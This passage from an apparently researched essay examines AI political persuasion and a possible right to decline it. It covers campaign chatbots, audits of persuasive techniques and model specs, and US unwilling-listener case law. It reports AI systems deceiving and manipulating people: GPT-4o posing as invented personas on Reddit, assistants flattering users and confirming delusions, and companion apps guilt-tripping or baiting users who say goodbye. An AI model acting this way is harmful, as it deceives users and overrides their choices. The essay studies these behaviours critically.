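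The estimates of scale depend on the same assumptions but are more informative about reach. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that paid all of them to talk to its chatbot would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or one vote for every 2,300 people who saw it. That is close to the one in 2,000 assumed for video. A conversation has 100 times the assumed effect of a video, but about 99% of people who see the advertisement don't have the conversation, which removes nearly all of that advantage.

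*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, and found that these newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. A more persuasive model has a larger effect on the people who click, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to click.

The number of votes depends on the response rate multiplied by the effect of each conversation, so doubling either would double it. But the response rate has more room to grow. The effect could perhaps grow a few times larger before it was limited by people who won't change their minds about anything. The response rate could in principle rise from 1% to 50%, and would if people started having these conversations without needing an advertisement to prompt them.

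### Texts from a candidate's AI

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections tried a more direct approach, using AI chatbots to text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people didn't want. He said that using the chatbots was probably his campaign's most complicated decision, but he went ahead because he thought they would help people feel that someone was listening.

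Campaigns give these systems approved material and instructions for talking to voters. One system can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what people care about, and some campaigns also use it to try to change people's minds. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that companies train to sound like the candidate. The head of one of these companies said the goal was to put the microphone back in the voter's hand. Others in the political texting business told NPR that campaign texts are a limited and annoying tool, and that AI won't improve them.

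The second group seems to have been closer to right about at least one campaign. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on why AI persuasion is so hard to find outside experiments, cites that campaign's report that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of every 10,000 voters targeted, that is 170 who replied and between 17 and 34 who stayed that long.

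Tadepalli thinks this is "far from powerful", which is probably true of it as a way to win an election. But 9 to 14 minutes, much less than an hour, was enough to shift opinions in the large experiments, and presumably more than 34 people stayed for ten minutes. The comparison is rough, because people put their phones down and come back, so an hour of texting may contain very little conversation.

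The low reply rate also meant that the campaign interrupted 9,830 people who ignored it in order to have 170 conversations. A human canvasser who got so few answers would soon give up, but a campaign using AI loses almost nothing by continuing. It has reason to contact more people when AI struggles to hold their attention. A right to refuse contact would spare people the nuisance of unwanted messages, even if those messages would not have changed anyone's mind.

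Even a reply that declines a conversation may give the campaign useful information. According to NPR, the bots collect information about what each voter wants from a representative, and campaigns use it to shape later messages. A voter who writes back that they care about the school roof but don't want to discuss it has told the campaign what matters to them. An opt-out that works by replying would require people to start a conversation with the system.

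Tadepalli also looks for signs that AI persuasion affected the results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

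This is weak evidence. Polls miss for many reasons, and without the advertisements they might have missed by five points. Most of the money also paid for AI-generated advertisements, which people watched or skipped like any others, so we can infer little about what an AI can do in conversation.

His other example is foreign influence operations. In its first report on operations that used ChatGPT, OpenAI covered five and rated none above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI can only report the operations it detects, and it began publishing these reports in 2024, when models were weaker. Still, the operators could not get strangers to pay attention, even though they were free to lie and some had government backing.

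### Reddit users who did not know

One covert experiment did reach people who were paying attention. In 2025, researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post through anonymous accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Linch writes that the AI was better at changing users' minds than about 98% of real users.

The AI invented people to make its arguments, posing in different replies as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. When the experiment became public, there was a backlash, and the researchers abandoned the study.

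Linch contrasts this result with OpenAI's own tests, in which contractors rated arguments that GPT-4o had written in the style of the forum. Those ratings put the model at about the 78th percentile. The gap might mean that the model was more persuasive when it was free to lie to people who didn't know it was an AI. The two tests also measured different things. Chen and colleagues point out that ratings of how persuasive a message seems rarely match how much it changes anyone's opinion, so the contractors may have been poor judges.

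The experiment provides little evidence about people who avoid arguments, because users of r/ChangeMyView go there to have them. They had agreed to let others try to persuade them on subjects they chose, but not to persuasion by an AI, or by a made-up person following a researcher's instructions.

They could not refuse it either. Users could stop reading a reply or block an account, as they could with any person, but someone who wanted to talk only to humans could not act on that wish because the AI accounts looked human. The false biographies made refusal harder still. A reader who might have challenged a chatbot's statistic would probably hesitate to question someone who said they had survived a rape. El-Sayed and colleagues would readily call this manipulation.

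A label saying "AI" may not have made the accounts less persuasive. In their immigration experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot tell some participants it was a human and others it was an AI, and found no difference in how much it changed their opinions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment with British participants in which a label alone also had little effect. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and what its instructions were, did reduce persuasion.

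These results suggest that people resist more when they know what the other side is trying to do. The Reddit users knew that repliers wanted to change their minds, since that is the forum's purpose, but they did not know who ran the accounts or that the life stories were false. Labeling a reply as coming from an AI can also matter even if it has no effect on persuasion, because some people may close the reply before reaching the argument. An experiment that requires everyone to take part in the conversation will not detect this.

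Disguising an AI also avoids the problem that made the Meta advertisements fail, which was getting people to talk to a chatbot. The users in the Zurich study thought they were talking to one another, so they did not have to be persuaded to use one. If people are free to ignore AI persuaders, whoever deploys one therefore has a reason to hide that it is an AI.

### Whether attention will stay scarce

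Several people who study AI persuasion expect it to remain weak outside experiments for some time. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems are very good at changing minds in experiments but calls this the easy part. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. David Rand, whose own experiments found large effects on voters, also describes getting people to engage at all as a high bar, according to AIhub.

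Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, read long, detailed messages, and treat the AI as trustworthy by default. A canvasser, by contrast, has to say something interesting before the door closes. Tadepalli also suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Linch considers a broader sense of persuasion that includes building relationships and attracting attention, and puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. In making this estimate, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments.

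In outline, the argument is:

1. An argument can only change the mind of someone who pays attention to it.
2. AI has become much better at arguing, but not at getting people to pay attention.
3. Therefore AI's skill at arguing will make little difference where people are free to ignore it.

The second step is the easiest to challenge. It holds for a campaign that texts strangers, but an assistant already has people's attention. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, describes the hundreds of millions of people who use tools like ChatGPT each week as a captive audience. Chen and colleagues, whose results Simon cites, say the risk is likely to grow as more people use chatbots. They also expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form something like a relationship with them, although a campaign would have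 to pay to build such relationships itself.

Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in the journal Science, reports the 73 conversations from 8,000 people and then gives the same reply, that many people start conversations with AI without being invited. The writer now habitually discusses the news with an AI.

Cheaper campaigning might also widen the reach of AI persuasion a little. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that low-cost chatbots will let campaigns with little money offer personal contact that once needed a large staff. Parsi's long-shot campaign fits that description. But if every campaign sends more texts, each text has more competition, and people may ignore them all more readily.

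Kalla's experiment counts against the expectation that attention will become easier to get. A persuader had eight weeks inside a chatbot that people were already using, and their opinions barely changed. Getting someone's attention for a recipe evidently doesn't secure it for economic policy. An assistant that kept steering conversations about recipes towards economics would soon annoy its users, who could leave.

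The limit on AI persuasion may therefore be how little attention people give to a particular question. People who expect AI persuasion to spread would need to show that users will ask their assistants about contested questions more often. That seems quite likely, since people who find an assistant reliable on small matters have a reason to ask it about bigger ones. If Kalla's effect was small because the policy came up with only one person in ten, and it later came up with five in ten, the average effect would rise from 0.036 to 0.18 standard deviations even if the AI argued no better. But if hidden arguments are weak, the average would stay low however often people asked.

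Covert persuasion may work better when people don't already have an opinion. Huxiu mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books and 68% of people chose it, compared with about half expected by chance. Covert persuasion may likewise work better on a ballot measure the voter first heard of an hour ago than on national economic policy.

The effect of greater reach may also be limited. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, whom Huxiu cites, notes that earlier communication technologies caused similar alarm, much of it exaggerated. Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who has studied AI persuasion since before ChatGPT, thinks people have had thousands of years to refine persuasion and that AI is closer to the upper limit of persuasiveness than to the lower one. Even if Willer is right, an AI that argued only as well as a good canvasser could have a large effect if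 everyone consulted it before voting.

If the attention argument is right and AI persuaders fail because people ignore them, then the freedom to ignore them is an important protection, and anyone who profits from persuasion has a reason to weaken it. They can pay people to listen (as Chen and colleagues did), pretend to be human (as the accounts on Reddit did), or put the argument inside a service that people can't easily do without. Ignoring texts from strangers protects a voter well against the first tactic, but much less against the other two.

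## Persuasion inside the assistants and companions people already use

A voter who asks an assistant what a yes vote would do has started the conversation, so there is no unwanted call to refuse. Any persuasion they object to may also be in the same sentence as the information they need.

Suppose the assistant replies that the measure would let the district borrow money to replace a leaking roof before the damage gets more expensive. This explains what the measure does, but it is also most of the argument for voting yes. The assistant could give this reply without being told to take a side. Kalla's chatbot was told to argue in secret and barely changed opinions, so an assistant without such instructions may not swing many votes. People may still want to know how often assistants try to steer them and what happens when someone objects.

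### Persuasive techniques in ordinary answers

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It defines spontaneous persuasion as the use of persuasive techniques in everyday conversations that don't call for persuasion.

Each conversation began with a one-sentence question based on one of 40 Reddit posts, the ten most upvoted from each of four forums covering politics, mental health, marketing and simple explanations of difficult subjects. A language model played the user, asking the question and following up in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. Each of the five models wrote the AI's side, once with minimal instructions and once with instructions to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations (40 × 15 × 5 × 2).

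Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled up to three techniques in each AI reply, from a list of 40. It found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of them, and framing, which means presenting something in a particular light, in 34.3%. Encouragement appeared in 19.6% of all replies but in 53.1% of those about mental health. The user's style made little difference, but the models differed. Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence, and the Chinese model Qwen3 more on positive emotion. Poungpeth and colleagues infer that these patterns come from how companies train their models. If so, companies could presumably change them.

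A rate of almost 100% is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of techniques is very broad. The labelling instructions gave a step-by-step explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as an example of an appeal to logic. By that standard, most encyclopedia articles are persuasive. The reply about the roof would certainly count, and perhaps only a reply as bare as the ballot deadline would not. A reply can also count without any attempt to change the user's mind, so much of what the audit found is not persuasion in the usual sense.

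The labelling was also imprecise. Two experts labelled a sample of 53 replies, and about 42% of the techniques the model marked in those replies were marked by neither expert. This casts more doubt on the figures for particular techniques than on the overall rate. If the model marked three techniques in a reply and its errors were independent, all three would be wrong only about 7% of the time.

For comparison, Poungpeth and colleagues labelled 372 of the top human comments on the same Reddit posts. Only 63.4% contained a persuasive technique, and only 22.6% appealed to logic. People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony, and only they made threats. The comparison is uneven because the AI replies answered someone who had asked for help, while a popular Reddit comment may be a joke for other readers. Longer replies also have more room for techniques.

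When the researchers told the models to persuade, appeals to logic rose to 77.4% and framing rose by 18 points, but prompts for reflection, such as asking a smoker why they want to quit now, fell from about 21% to 3.7%. This may be the most useful result for a right to decline, because an auditor who suspected that a company had told its assistant to argue for something could check whether the assistant had stopped asking users what they thought. However, a company that knew about this check could easily put the questions back.

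The audit involved no real users, so it can't show that anyone's mind changed. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that a message can contain these techniques without being persuasive. The best evidence that ordinary answers influence people is still the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, in which models that weren't told to take a side shifted people's opinions on policy. To find out whether the techniques were responsible, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get answers with or without them.

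### What happens when a user objects

A voter who notices the assistant making a case might tell it to stop. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied the similar question of how 14 models respond when users dispute their answers.

The researchers wrote 210 questions on seven subjects, including health, law and politics. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. After a model answered, the researchers sent it a prewritten challenge in mild, medium or strong wording. The six kinds of challenge included saying that the answer was false and saying that the advice could cause harm. This produced 32,340 replies, which another language model coded.

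The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, but they validated the user in 85%, by apologising, praising them or agreeing with part of what they said. They openly pushed back in only 2.3%. About a third of replies contained an apology. The models kept their original claim in 59% of those, compared with 68% of replies without an apology, so an apology is a poor sign that the model has changed its position.

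Keeping the claim was often right, since about 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct and the researchers challenged correct and incorrect answers alike. An assistant that abandoned true answers whenever someone objected would be worse than a stubborn one. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of replies, while a small, older DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

The six challenges did not include a request that the model stop giving its view. The closest was an objection that the model wasn't qualified to advise on the subject. Models kept their advice 6.7 percentage points less often after this challenge than after challenges to advice in general. The drop was 26 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, while Claude Opus 4.6 became slightly more likely to keep its advice. The same objection might therefore end one assistant's advice and have no effect on another's.

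A request to stop might work better than any of these challenges, because it gives the model an instruction instead of disputing its answer. But if a model treated the request as another disagreement, the voter could well get an apology followed by the same argument for the roof.

Referrals also varied by subject. When users challenged advice about health, the models referred them to someone else, such as a doctor, in 57% of replies, compared with 49% for law and only 14% for politics. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that this is because politics has no recognised profession to refer people to. If so, assistants may be least likely to refer users to someone else on politics, where many people would most like them to.

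The conversations were short, with a single challenge each, and the models ran outside the companies' own chat apps with a one-line instruction to be helpful. An assistant in everyday use might respond differently, especially to a user who keeps objecting.

### When the user wants a verdict

Unlike these two studies, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed real conversations. It covered 1.5 million that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude over one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The study looked for signs of disempowerment, which it defines as a conversation leading someone to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

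To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the conversations. A small Claude model first screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. Transcripts rarely show a user's values, so the ratings mostly measure the risk of harm rather than harm itself.

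Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality (for instance, by confirming a delusion), appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds was much more common in personal conversations. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate for software development, which made up about 40% of all use, was below 1%.

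These rates depend on how well one Anthropic model can judge another. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" could count as agreeing with a "mild". The screening step also missed about 10% of the relevant conversations. The rates are therefore rough, but the difference between relationships and software is large enough that it is probably real.

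In the typical case of reality distortion, the user wanted confirmation and Claude gave it. Some users described neighbours or government agencies spying on them, and Claude treated everyday coincidences as proof. Others asked for verdicts on their partners, and Claude called the partners abusive or narcissistic after hearing one side. Many asked Claude to write their messages, and the researchers report that some who sent them to family members or former partners regretted it at once, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

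Researchers found signs in 0.048% of the transcripts that the conversation had actually distorted the user's beliefs. These users adopted conspiracy theories, for example, and some ended relationships or confronted people as a result. This is the closest any of these audits comes to showing that people changed their minds. The figure is probably an underestimate, since few people return to a chatbot to report that it misled them. But there was no control group, so someone who already suspected their neighbours, for instance, might have become more certain even without Claude.

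A right to decline persuasion would not have helped most of these users, because they had asked for the responses they got. Users also seemed to like such responses. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Companies often use such ratings in training, so they may be teaching models to respond this way more often.

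A refusal that covered every subject could even make matters worse. Suppose a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him has told his assistant never to try to change his mind. Telling him that the blinking light next door is probably a smoke alarm, or suggesting that he talk to a doctor, would be trying to change his mind. An assistant that followed his instruction strictly could only agree with him or avoid the subject. The voter's refusal does not carry this risk, because it covers only the case for one side of a ballot measure and leaves the assistant free to correct mistakes.

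### Companions that resist a goodbye

Ending a conversation is the simplest way to refuse further persuasion. People often end chats with companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, by saying goodbye, as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the apps reply.

Researchers tested six popular companion apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye using a line from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that leaving would hurt it. In others, it hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie it had just taken.

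The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. It focuses on mental health, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one. Unlike the others, it sold no premium extras at the time. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them, but one app isn't enough to show that the business model explains the difference.

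Some of the replies may not reflect a company's strategy to keep people online. Character.ai, for example, hosts millions of user-created characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A character in a melodrama who grabs the user's arm may be staying in role, and some users may enjoy it. De Freitas and colleagues observed the apps' replies but not the reasons for them. But the tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so users can encounter them without first building a long relationship.

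To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built a companion and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
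| Plea not to abandon the companion | 42 | 0.9 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while the other tactics tended to provoke angry replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, even when the companion had just described restraining them.

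The researchers told these participants when to say goodbye, so they had not really decided to leave, and some may have been happy to continue. Everyone got the same instruction, though, so this doesn't explain the differences between the groups. Eighty extra seconds is also a minor inconvenience to most people, but the participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and the effect on someone who talks to one every night might be larger or smaller.

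These replies to goodbyes are much clearer evidence of a problem with refusal than the audit of everyday answers. The person has said they want to stop, and the reply tries to change their mind, often succeeding for a while. The pleas and false hints fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, so a rule against manipulation could cover them. A rule that the first goodbye must end the conversation would be simpler, because nobody would have to judge whether a reply was manipulative.

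Companies have some reason to drop the cruder tactics even if no rule requires it. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that needy and coercive replies did the most to make people want to abandon the app and criticise it to others. But hinting that there was one more thing to say kept people longest, and only about 4% of those who replied to the hint reacted negatively. Customer complaints would therefore put less pressure on companies to drop this tactic than any other.

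### What the companies' rules promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first version, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. This was very close to what the voter wants, and it applied to everyone without their having to ask.

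A later version, which OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, told models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to help them make their own best decisions. This protects the voter less, because an assistant with no agenda might still conclude that the roof needs replacing and explain why. But it is better for the man who suspects his neighbours, because an assistant can tell him he is probably wrong without having an agenda. The original default, read literally, would have discouraged that.

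In its October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI also promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. Neither promise clearly rules out honest advocacy that the user doesn't want.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganised the rules around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value could support either side in the voter's case, because a good argument may help the voter understand the measure, but going without one leaves more of the choice to them.

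The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version of the Model Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A fair summary that happens to favour one side of a ballot measure would be a hard case.

A user who wants no advocacy can tell the assistant so. OpenAI's models follow a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Users can override most of the default guidelines, so a voter using ChatGPT should be able to ask for the facts without arguments for voting yes. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it prefers this arrangement to having models decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for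 society.

But developers' instructions take priority over users', so users have the least control in products whose developers most want to persuade them. If the school campaign builds a voter-information app on an OpenAI model and tells it to argue for a yes vote, that instruction takes priority over a voter's request to stop. The rules against manipulation would still apply, but the campaign could stay within them by making its case honestly.

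Published rules also describe only what a company intends. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version of its rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the rules. The company could use similar tests to check how often an assistant keeps arguing after a user has told it not to.

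On the day OpenAI published the new rules, it also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to flatter people less. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, the update applied to the free and cheapest plans, while the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans stayed the same.

Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's constitution*, which the company uses in training and treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to it and promises to be open about the differences. In their study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, even if it is well meant. They also found Claude passing judgement on people's partners,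 which suggests how far a model can depart from that view in practice.

*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, a critique from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, raises the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to someone comparing it with a competitor. A user who asked which assistant to pay for would want to know this, and might reasonably prefer a list of prices and features to a recommendation. The same conflict of interest would arise over products advertised inside an assistant.

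### Switching the assistant off

Telling an assistant not to argue works only if the model follows the instruction. Switching the assistant off works regardless, but the voter would then lose the explanation of where to sign the envelope along with the arguments for the measure. That is a reasonable trade for someone who rarely uses the assistant, but a bad one for someone who has trouble reading the ballot's legal language.

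Anyone can delete an assistant that is a separate app, but people depend on the company to provide a switch when the assistant is built into a phone, search engine or messaging service. What the switch turns off matters as much as whether it exists. Removing a chat button from a search page, for example, would not help the voter much if the page still opened with an AI-written summary of the school measure.

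A switch is also of little use to people who have no other way to get what they need. If the county replaced its election helpline with a chatbot, the voter could refuse to use it but would have to get the deadline elsewhere. To make that refusal practical, the county would have to keep a person answering the phone or post the plain facts on a page people could read without asking an AI.

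## What courts and AI laws say about unwilling listeners

No court appears to have decided whether people have a right to use an AI assistant without hearing its arguments. But for more than 80 years, US courts have heard cases about people who did not want a caller at the door, an advertisement in the post or a radio on the bus. The courts call them unwilling listeners, meaning people who have not agreed to receive a message and want to avoid it. Most of the cases are about the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, so the listener's wishes usually come up when a city or state is defending a law that limits a speaker, and only rarely because a listener has sued.

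### The doorbell and the bus

Struthers, Ohio, was a steel town where many people worked nights and slept during the day. The city made it a crime to summon people to their doors to hand them leaflets, and fined a Jehovah's Witness $10 for advertising a religious meeting that way. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), overturned her conviction. The city had replaced each householder's judgement with its own, and would have punished her even if the person who opened the door had been delighted. (The householder in this case was more annoyed than pleased, but the ordinance did not depend on that.)

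The justices pointed to a narrower, opt-out law, which would punish callers only for ringing at a home whose occupant had made clear that they wanted no visitors. The Court also noted that going door to door is essential to "the poorly financed causes of little people". Chatbots are also cheap, and arguably just as essential to a long-shot campaign like Parsi's in West Virginia. A state that stopped AI systems from arguing with anyone about ballot measures would therefore have much the same problem as Struthers, but a state that protected only the people who had refused would not.

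The U.S. Supreme Court was less sympathetic to salesmen. In *Breard v. Alexandria* (1951), it upheld an ordinance under which police in Alexandria, Louisiana, had arrested Jack Breard for selling magazine subscriptions door to door without an invitation. The ruling in effect let cities make door-to-door sales opt-in. The Court has since given advertising more protection, so a similar ordinance might be struck down today.

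In 1949 the company that ran Washington's streetcars and buses was fitting them with radios, which played about 90% music, 5% announcements and 5% advertisements. Two passengers objected, and the D.C. Circuit ruled largely in their favour in *Pollak v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia* (1951). The appeals court observed that most people in the city had to use the service, and that the broadcasts had replaced "freedom of attention with forced listening".

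The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this ruling in *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak* (1952). It held that people have less privacy on a bus than at home, and that one objector could not overrule everybody else. In a survey, 93.4% of passengers were not opposed to the radios, and only 3% were firmly against them.

The justices did not decide whether passengers could refuse political messages, because nobody had seriously claimed that the company was broadcasting propaganda. Justice Hugo Black would have allowed the music but not news, speeches or propaganda. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, called the passengers a captive audience. He argued that people can switch off a radio at home or leave a restaurant, but a commuter has to sit and listen, or try not to. According to an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, courts and scholars have cited the case as much for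 the dissent as for the ruling.

A voter who can reach the county's election office only through its chatbot is in much the same position as the commuter. But the passengers lost mainly because a loudspeaker plays to the whole bus, so nobody could give the objectors silence without taking away other people's music. That reason does not apply to a chatbot, which talks to each user separately and can leave out the case for the school measure for one voter while still making it to the next.

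Another difficulty for the passengers was that the constitutional rights they relied on limit only the government. The Court was willing to consider those rights because a public commission had investigated the radios and let them stay. A voter might use the same rights against the county's chatbot, but would normally need a law passed for the purpose to refuse persuasion by a private company's assistant.

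### Refusing a sender's mail

Congress passed such a law for mail. By 1967, complaints to the US Postmaster General about lewd advertising had risen from 50,000 a year to 250,000. Under the law, householders who received an advertisement they considered "erotically arousing or sexually provocative" could have the Post Office order the sender not to send them any more mail and to delete their names from its mailing lists. If the sender carried on, the government could ask a court to enforce the order, and a sender who defied the court risked punishment for contempt.

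Publishers, mail-order firms and mailing-list dealers challenged the law, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Rowan v. U.S. Post Office Dept* (1970). Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that householders would miss information and arguments that they ideally ought to consider, but he wrote that "no one has a right to press even 'good' ideas on an unwilling recipient". This is probably the closest the Court has come to endorsing a right to decline rational persuasion.

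The householder's judgment alone was enough for the law to apply. On the Supreme Court's reading, a householder could block even a dry goods catalogue by declaring it provocative. A lower court had thought that an order should cover only advertisements similar to the first one. The Supreme Court disagreed because people would then have had to keep inspecting their mail, and officials would have had to decide which advertisements were similar, which the Court thought was too much like censorship.

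This avoids the problem of defining persuasion by cutting off everything from one sender. That would work for a campaign's chatbot, but not for an assistant that the voter also needs for information. For the voter to refuse the arguments but keep the information, someone has to separate them, and the Court liked the law partly because it kept officials from making that kind of distinction. Software the voter chose could do it without raising the same concern.

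Justice William Brennan agreed with the result but worried about a provision that let parents add the names of children under 19, because parents might use it to cut off an 18-year-old's political or religious mail. Parental controls on an AI assistant could raise the same worry, particularly for someone about to vote for the first time.

### Outside a doctor's home and a clinic

For a month in 1985, opponents of abortion repeatedly gathered outside a doctor's house in Brookfield, Wisconsin, in groups of 11 to more than 40. The town responded by banning picketing at people's homes. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), saying there is "no right to force speech into the home of an unwilling listener". The Court read the ban narrowly, to cover only pickets in front of a particular house, so protesters could still march through the neighbourhood, knock on doors,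 and write to or phone residents.

The doctor did not have to put up a sign first. The Court presumed that people in that position would be unwilling listeners, because the picketers were targeting a single household that could not easily avoid them. A persuasive chatbot also targets one person, often at home, so it is more like the picket than a leaflet, although a voter can close the chat window. Brennan dissented this time, arguing that the town could have limited the size, hours and noise of a picket without banning a lone protester with a sign. A similar approach to AI would limit how long and how insistently a system could argue, without banning it from arguing.

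People usually have to put up with more unwanted speech in public. A 1993 Colorado law made an exception near hospitals and clinics. Within 100 feet of an entrance, nobody could knowingly come within eight feet of another person, without that person's consent, to give them a leaflet, show them a sign or engage in "oral protest, education, or counseling". This was a mild opt-in rule, because speakers could still stand where they were and talk to people walking past.

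In *Hill v. Colorado* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority agreed that free speech includes a right to try to change people's minds. But they quoted a 1921 ruling on labour disputes, under which someone may offer to talk to a stranger but may not keep following and pestering them after they decline. An AI companion that responds to a goodbye by hinting that it has more to say does something similar, though less frightening.

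The majority said in a footnote that the "right" to be let alone is more accurately an interest that states can choose to protect. A state may therefore pass a law to protect people who want to avoid persuasion, but if it doesn't, the ruling gives them no grounds to sue.

The present Court might not go even that far. In *Coalition Life v. City of Carbondale, Illinois*, it declined to hear a challenge to a city's near copy of the Colorado law. Justice Clarence Thomas (2025) dissented, arguing that later decisions had left almost nothing of the Colorado ruling. One of his main objections was that the city's law restricted speakers according to what they meant to say. A stranger could not walk right up to a patient to protest, educate or counsel, but could do so to talk about anything else. In 2015 the Court held that rules that draw distinctions based on a speaker's message are presumptively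 unconstitutional, and in 2022 a majority said that the Colorado ruling had distorted First Amendment law. As of February 2025, though, the Court had not overruled the Colorado decision, and lower courts were still following it.

His objection would also apply to a right to decline persuasion, because what an assistant could say would depend on whether it was arguing or informing.

### Sales calls and political calls

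The national Do Not Call list is the best-known American scheme for refusing persuasion. Two federal agencies created it in 2003, and people soon registered more than 50 million phone numbers. Most companies may not make sales calls to those numbers, but charities and political campaigns may still call them. Telemarketers argued that this distinction violated the First Amendment.

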